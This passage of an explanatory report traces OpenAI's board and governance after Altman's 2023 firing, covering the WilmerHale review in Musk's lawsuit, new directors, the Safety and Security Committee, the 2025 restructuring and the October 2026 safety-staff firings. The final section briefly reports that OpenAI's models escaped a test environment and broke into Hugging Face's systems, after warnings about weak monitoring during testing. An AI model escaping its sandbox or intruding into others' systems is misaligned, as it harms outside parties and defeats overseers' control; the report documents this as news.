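Musk's lawsuit gave outsiders their best chance to learn more than the summary disclosed. In July 2025 Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing, agreeing that they were relevant to Musk's charitable trust and fraud claims (Eslinger, *OpenAI Must Give Musk Info On Altman Firing In Fraud Suit*, 2025). He also granted Musk's request for material on alleged conflicts of interest involving Altman and Brockman (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). Hixson ordered Musk, in turn, to produce documents to support his claim that OpenAI had broken a contract with him.

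Documents found to be relevant can still be privileged. Seven months later, Musk was still complaining that he could not properly examine the review's scope or independence, so the order had probably not given him much of WilmerHale's own work.

Musk's lawyers made that complaint on 24 February 2026 in a motion in limine, a pretrial request that the judge keep certain evidence from the jury. According to PYMNTS, they expected OpenAI to present a one-sided summary of the review and feared that jurors would defer to a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves. The motion also accused OpenAI of disclosing privileged material selectively. In essence, Musk objected that OpenAI wanted to tell jurors the favourable conclusion while using privilege to keep him from testing how the lawyers had reached it.

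Judge Gonzalez Rogers partly granted the motion on 25 March in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). She let witnesses testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about the firing, which she called "neither surprising nor controversial". But she barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling jurors that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation and that the company had relied on it. She reasoned that if OpenAI used the scope or nature of the investigation to strengthen its case, the court would need to hold "a mini-trial on the investigation itself".

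She also saw no basis for admitting the five exhibits attached to the motion. These were the resolutions for the board to adopt, the press release announcing the results, two sets of emails about media coverage and a social media post by Murati. None was a report by WilmerHale. This is consistent with what Farrow and Marantz revealed weeks later, but OpenAI was unlikely to have offered the court a privileged report even if it had one.

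*Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) fairly summarized the ruling as excluding the investigation, but the judge did not rule on whether the lawyers had been independent or had done their work well. She applied similar reasoning in the same order to evidence unrelated to WilmerHale. OpenAI's witnesses could mention their negotiations with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over the company's restructuring, but could not tell jurors that neither official had objected. She likewise refused to let the case turn into a mini-trial about Musk's AI company, xAI.

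A published report might not have helped OpenAI much at trial either. Musk had also objected that the evidence contained hearsay, meaning out-of-court statements offered to prove that their content is true. Even a thorough WilmerHale report would have been open to the same objection.

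## Who joined the board in March 2024, and what became of the reforms?

OpenAI expanded its board from three directors to seven on the day it announced the end of the review. Altman returned, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Nicole Seligman and Fidji Simo joined as new directors. The other members were Summers, D'Angelo and Taylor, who chaired the board.

OpenAI (2024) published biographies of the three new directors. Desmond-Hellmann, a physician, ran the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation from 2014 to 2020 and was chancellor of the University of California, San Francisco, before that. Earlier, she was president of product development at the biotechnology company Genentech, where she helped lead the development of the first gene-targeted cancer drugs. Seligman, a lawyer, oversaw legal and compliance matters worldwide as Sony's general counsel, and her clients in private practice included Bill and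 Hillary Clinton. Simo was chief executive of the grocery delivery company Instacart. According to Singh and Bajwa's *Factbox-Who are OpenAI's new board members?*, she had run the Facebook app from 2019 to 2021. Each of the three also sat on the board of at least one other large company.

OpenAI stressed the new directors' experience of leading global organizations, dealing with regulators and governing nonprofits. This was a good argument for appointing them, because the previous board had rushed Altman's firing and mishandled steps that experienced directors take routinely. A former general counsel would probably have insisted on a proper inquiry first. Desmond-Hellmann had also worked in an industry where companies must convince a regulator that a product is safe before they can sell it, which AI developers did not have to do.

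None of the three new directors was known for work on AI safety, and their biographies mention none, but Taylor had promised in November that the new board's experience would extend to safety and policy. The board had lost Toner, who worked on AI policy, and Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the new directors replaced neither kind of expertise. Directors without a technical background can hire advisers, but they still have to recognize when management's answer is incomplete.

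OpenAI called the appointments a "first step", and five months later it added a specialist in AI safety to the board. So the criticism of the March 2024 board is fair, but it applies less to the board after that addition.

Musk made a different complaint in his lawsuit. He alleged that OpenAI had filled the board with people aligned with Altman and Brockman, leaving independent directors in the minority. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) recounts this allegation without deciding whether it was true.

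### Altman's return to the board

Only Altman got his board seat back. OpenAI endorsed both him and Brockman as leaders in the same announcement, which probably explains why some journalists reported that both men had rejoined the board.

The difference affects how easily the board could dismiss Altman again. Suppose this takes a majority of all directors. A board of the six other directors would need four votes, and a board of seven that includes Altman also needs four, so his own vote gives him no extra protection. If Brockman had returned as well, the board would have had eight members, and Altman's opponents would have needed five of the six remaining directors. That would still have been easier than in November 2023, when the prior board had no vote to spare.

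Altman's board seat gave him mostly information and influence. A director normally receives the board's papers, joins its discussions and votes on new members. To discuss his conduct as chief executive, the other directors would have to arrange to meet without him, and he might notice. The secrecy that Sutskever had thought necessary would be harder to keep, especially if the directors followed a fuller process.

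There are also good reasons to give a chief executive a board seat, as American companies commonly do. The other directors can question the person who knows most about the business, and he shares legal responsibility for what they decide. As a safeguard, companies usually keep him off the committees that set his pay, check the accounts and choose directors. OpenAI did not mention such a safeguard in March 2024, though it accepted one in 2025.

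### Four reforms in four lines

OpenAI announced four governance reforms alongside the appointments and gave each a single line, without publishing the texts.

OpenAI said it had adopted new corporate governance guidelines. Boards use such guidelines to set out how they work, including how they select directors, assess the chief executive and meet without management. OpenAI did not say whether its guidelines addressed the weaknesses WilmerHale found in the firing by requiring directors to investigate a complaint and hear the chief executive's answer before dismissing him.

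OpenAI also said it was strengthening its conflict-of-interest policy. Under such a policy, directors and executives must disclose certain outside interests and stay out of certain decisions. OpenAI did not explain what had been weak about the old version, so outsiders could not tell whether the new one would have required Altman to tell the board that he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund.

The whistleblower hotline was meant to take anonymous reports from all employees and contractors. This addressed a problem, because in 2023 the complaints about Altman had reached the outside directors informally. But OpenAI did not say in March 2024 who would read the reports or handle one about the chief executive. It later published a policy on how staff can raise concerns, though there is no known public record of how many people have used the hotline or what came of their reports.

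Finally, OpenAI created additional board committees. It named only one, Mission and Strategy, which was to focus on carrying out the company's core mission, and did not list its members. The committee still existed in October 2025, when OpenAI promised the California Attorney General (2025) that the committee's members would be available to meet his office twice a year. That promise shows little about the committee's work.

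The same agreement commits OpenAI to "robust corporate governance guidelines and conflict of interest policies", but again does not reproduce them. The nonprofit must approve in writing any amendment to the for-profit company's guidelines, which makes them harder to weaken.

### The Safety and Security Committee

On 28 May 2024 OpenAI (2024) announced a Safety and Security Committee to make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Its members were Taylor, D'Angelo, Seligman and Altman. This committee was not on the March list, but it has the best public record of any of the committees.

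Sutskever and Jan Leike, another senior safety researcher, had both left the company that month, and Leike accused OpenAI of neglecting safety in favour of "shiny products". Fortune (2024) pointed out that Altman's role on the committee could draw scrutiny given such criticism. He would be helping to review decisions he was responsible for as chief executive.

OpenAI then added directors with more relevant expertise. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency, joined the board and the committee on 13 June. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University and works mainly on the safety and robustness of AI systems, followed in August. OpenAI said his appointment strengthened its governance with "expertise in AI safety and alignment", which implied that the board could use more of it. In September 2024 Kolter became the committee's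 chair, and Altman and Taylor left it.

The board set out the committee's powers that month in a document that OpenAI has not published. The California agreement quotes part of it and confirms that the committee can halt a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.

Kolter testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had used its authority. "There were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models," he said, adding that requests for more data had delayed others and that the company had not pushed back. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), which opposed OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this testimony and called it encouraging. But Kolter gave few details, so it is hard to judge whether the delays were important or routine.

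The group also found no public evidence that the nonprofit employed anyone to help the committee oversee the company. The committee's members are part-time directors overseeing a company with thousands of employees, which limits what they can find out for themselves, much as it limited the prior board.

### Departures and arrivals

Microsoft gave up its non-voting observer seat in July 2024. Deannah Templeton, a longtime Microsoft employee, had held it since November 2023. According to the court's order on Musk's request for an injunction, Microsoft withdrew voluntarily after antitrust regulators began to investigate the arrangement.

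Adebayo Ogunlesi, an infrastructure investor, joined the board in January 2025. In May of that year OpenAI announced that Simo, whom it had appointed to the board 14 months earlier to help supervise Altman, would leave Instacart to run its applications business and report to him. The board therefore lost one of its three new outside members, though there is nothing sinister in a company hiring someone it has come to know as a director.

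Summers resigned in November 2025, after a congressional committee released his correspondence with the convicted sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure was unrelated to the review, but it left Taylor as the only director known to have heard WilmerHale's findings directly from the lawyers. By June 2026, OpenAI's *Our structure* listed eight directors, not including Summers or Simo.

### How the 2025 restructuring changed the board's power

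On 28 October 2025 OpenAI completed a restructuring that split the board's job in two. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission). The Foundation received 26% of the Group's shares, then worth about $130 billion, and kept the sole right to appoint the Group's directors, whom it can replace at any time.

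OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* described the result as "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry today." Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) judged it clearly worse than the old structure, in which the nonprofit controlled the business's management, but much better than OpenAI's original proposal. These views are compatible, since few of OpenAI's competitors have a nonprofit in charge.

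The practical difficulty is that almost the same people sit on both boards. When the Foundation's directors ask whether the Group's directors are serving the mission, they are mostly asking about themselves. OpenAI defended the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance". The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities and could have challenged the restructuring, allowed it on several conditions:

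- on safety and security matters, the Group's directors may consider only the mission and must disregard shareholders' financial interests;
- the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the Group;
- most of the Group's directors must be independent, though the Group's own board decides who qualifies;
- only independent directors may sit on the Group's audit, pay and nominating committees, which excludes Altman;
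- directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training in their duties to each.

The restructuring also gave investors a power they lacked when the prior board fired Altman. According to Not For Private Gain, a two-thirds vote of the Group's shareholders can remove directors, although shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. Those other shareholders held about 74% of the Group when the restructuring closed, so if the Foundation objected, roughly nine-tenths of their shares would have to be voted for removal. That would be difficult, but nearly the whole staff and the largest investor opposed the directors in November 2023, and a future board that dismissed a popular chief executive would have to consider that shareholders might unite against it. Even if they removed directors, the Foundation would still choose the replacements.

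### The present board

The attorneys general also wanted a second director, besides Kolter, who would sit only on the Foundation's board. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) set a one-year deadline.

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI added David Vélez, founder of the Latin American digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the American bank BNY, to both of its boards. The OpenAI Foundation emphasized their experience of building and leading large institutions. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, saw the appointments as preparation for selling shares to the public, possibly in 2027. Not For Private Gain noted that both men's companies are OpenAI customers profiled on its website. A conflict-of-interest policy should cover such relationships, but outsiders can't tell how OpenAI's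 policy treats them without seeing the text.

Paul Christiano's appointment followed on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline. He led research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining both boards, but the OpenAI Foundation stated that he would be a director of the Foundation and only a non-voting observer at the Group, as the condition required.

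His appointment appears to satisfy Delaware's requirement. Under California's slightly different wording, "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" will serve only on the nonprofit's board. If "current" meant someone who was already a director in October 2025, a newcomer would not count. The attorney general may well not care about this technical point, since Christiano seems better qualified for the role than most of the people who would qualify under that reading.

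His appointment is harder to describe as friendly to management than any other since the firing. Ammon News' *OpenAI adds a prominent AI doomer to its board of directors* (2026) quotes a statement in which he warned of a catastrophic loss of control over AI and said the industry, including OpenAI, was not "currently on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level." He also joined the Safety and Security Committee.

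If nobody has left since June, the Foundation has eleven directors in December 2026: Taylor, D'Angelo, Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Seligman, Nakasone, Kolter, Ogunlesi, Vélez, Vince and Christiano. All but Kolter and Christiano also sit on the Group's board. Five of the seven members of the expanded March 2024 board remain.

### The hotline and the firings of October 2026

A dispute in autumn 2026 raised the question of how OpenAI's employees can report safety concerns. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an outside research group, to examine the incident. Around the start of October, it fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical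 contact.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its policies. Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026) reported that the company told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the firings to METR or Hugging Face. AP's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI also called the matter a "breach of trust".

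The researchers replied in a four-page letter on 8 October. They denied leaking concerns about a new model to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They wrote that such abrupt dismissals were "chilling the open culture OpenAI has prized in the past" and that colleagues were now afraid to speak. Korbak said OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said she was given a different reason, that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting and had failed to remove it when she asked.

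These accounts conflict, and OpenAI has not published the evidence that might settle which is right. They do show that an employee's legal protection depends heavily on where a complaint goes. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, explained that California law generally protects people who report wrongdoing to the government or inside their company, but not those who go to private outsiders or the press. On his reading, a report through the company's hotline could be protected, but the same information sent to an outside safety group would not be. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, agreed that the three probably would not qualify for protection on what was known.

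Legal protection is of limited use if employees don't trust the channel. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information. They also asked him to say by 13 November whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones before firing them and found disappearing messages switched on in their chats with an outside safety researcher. If that is true, other employees could doubt that an anonymous report would stay anonymous, even if OpenAI had good grounds for the search.

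The hotline is not known to have played any part in the affair. Neither side mentioned it in the explanations Fortune reported, and there is no sign that any of the three used it or that OpenAI faulted them for not doing so. According to the lawmakers' letter, which cites The New York Times, two employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face breach that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. It is not publicly known whether either employee also tried the hotline or whether the warning reached the board.
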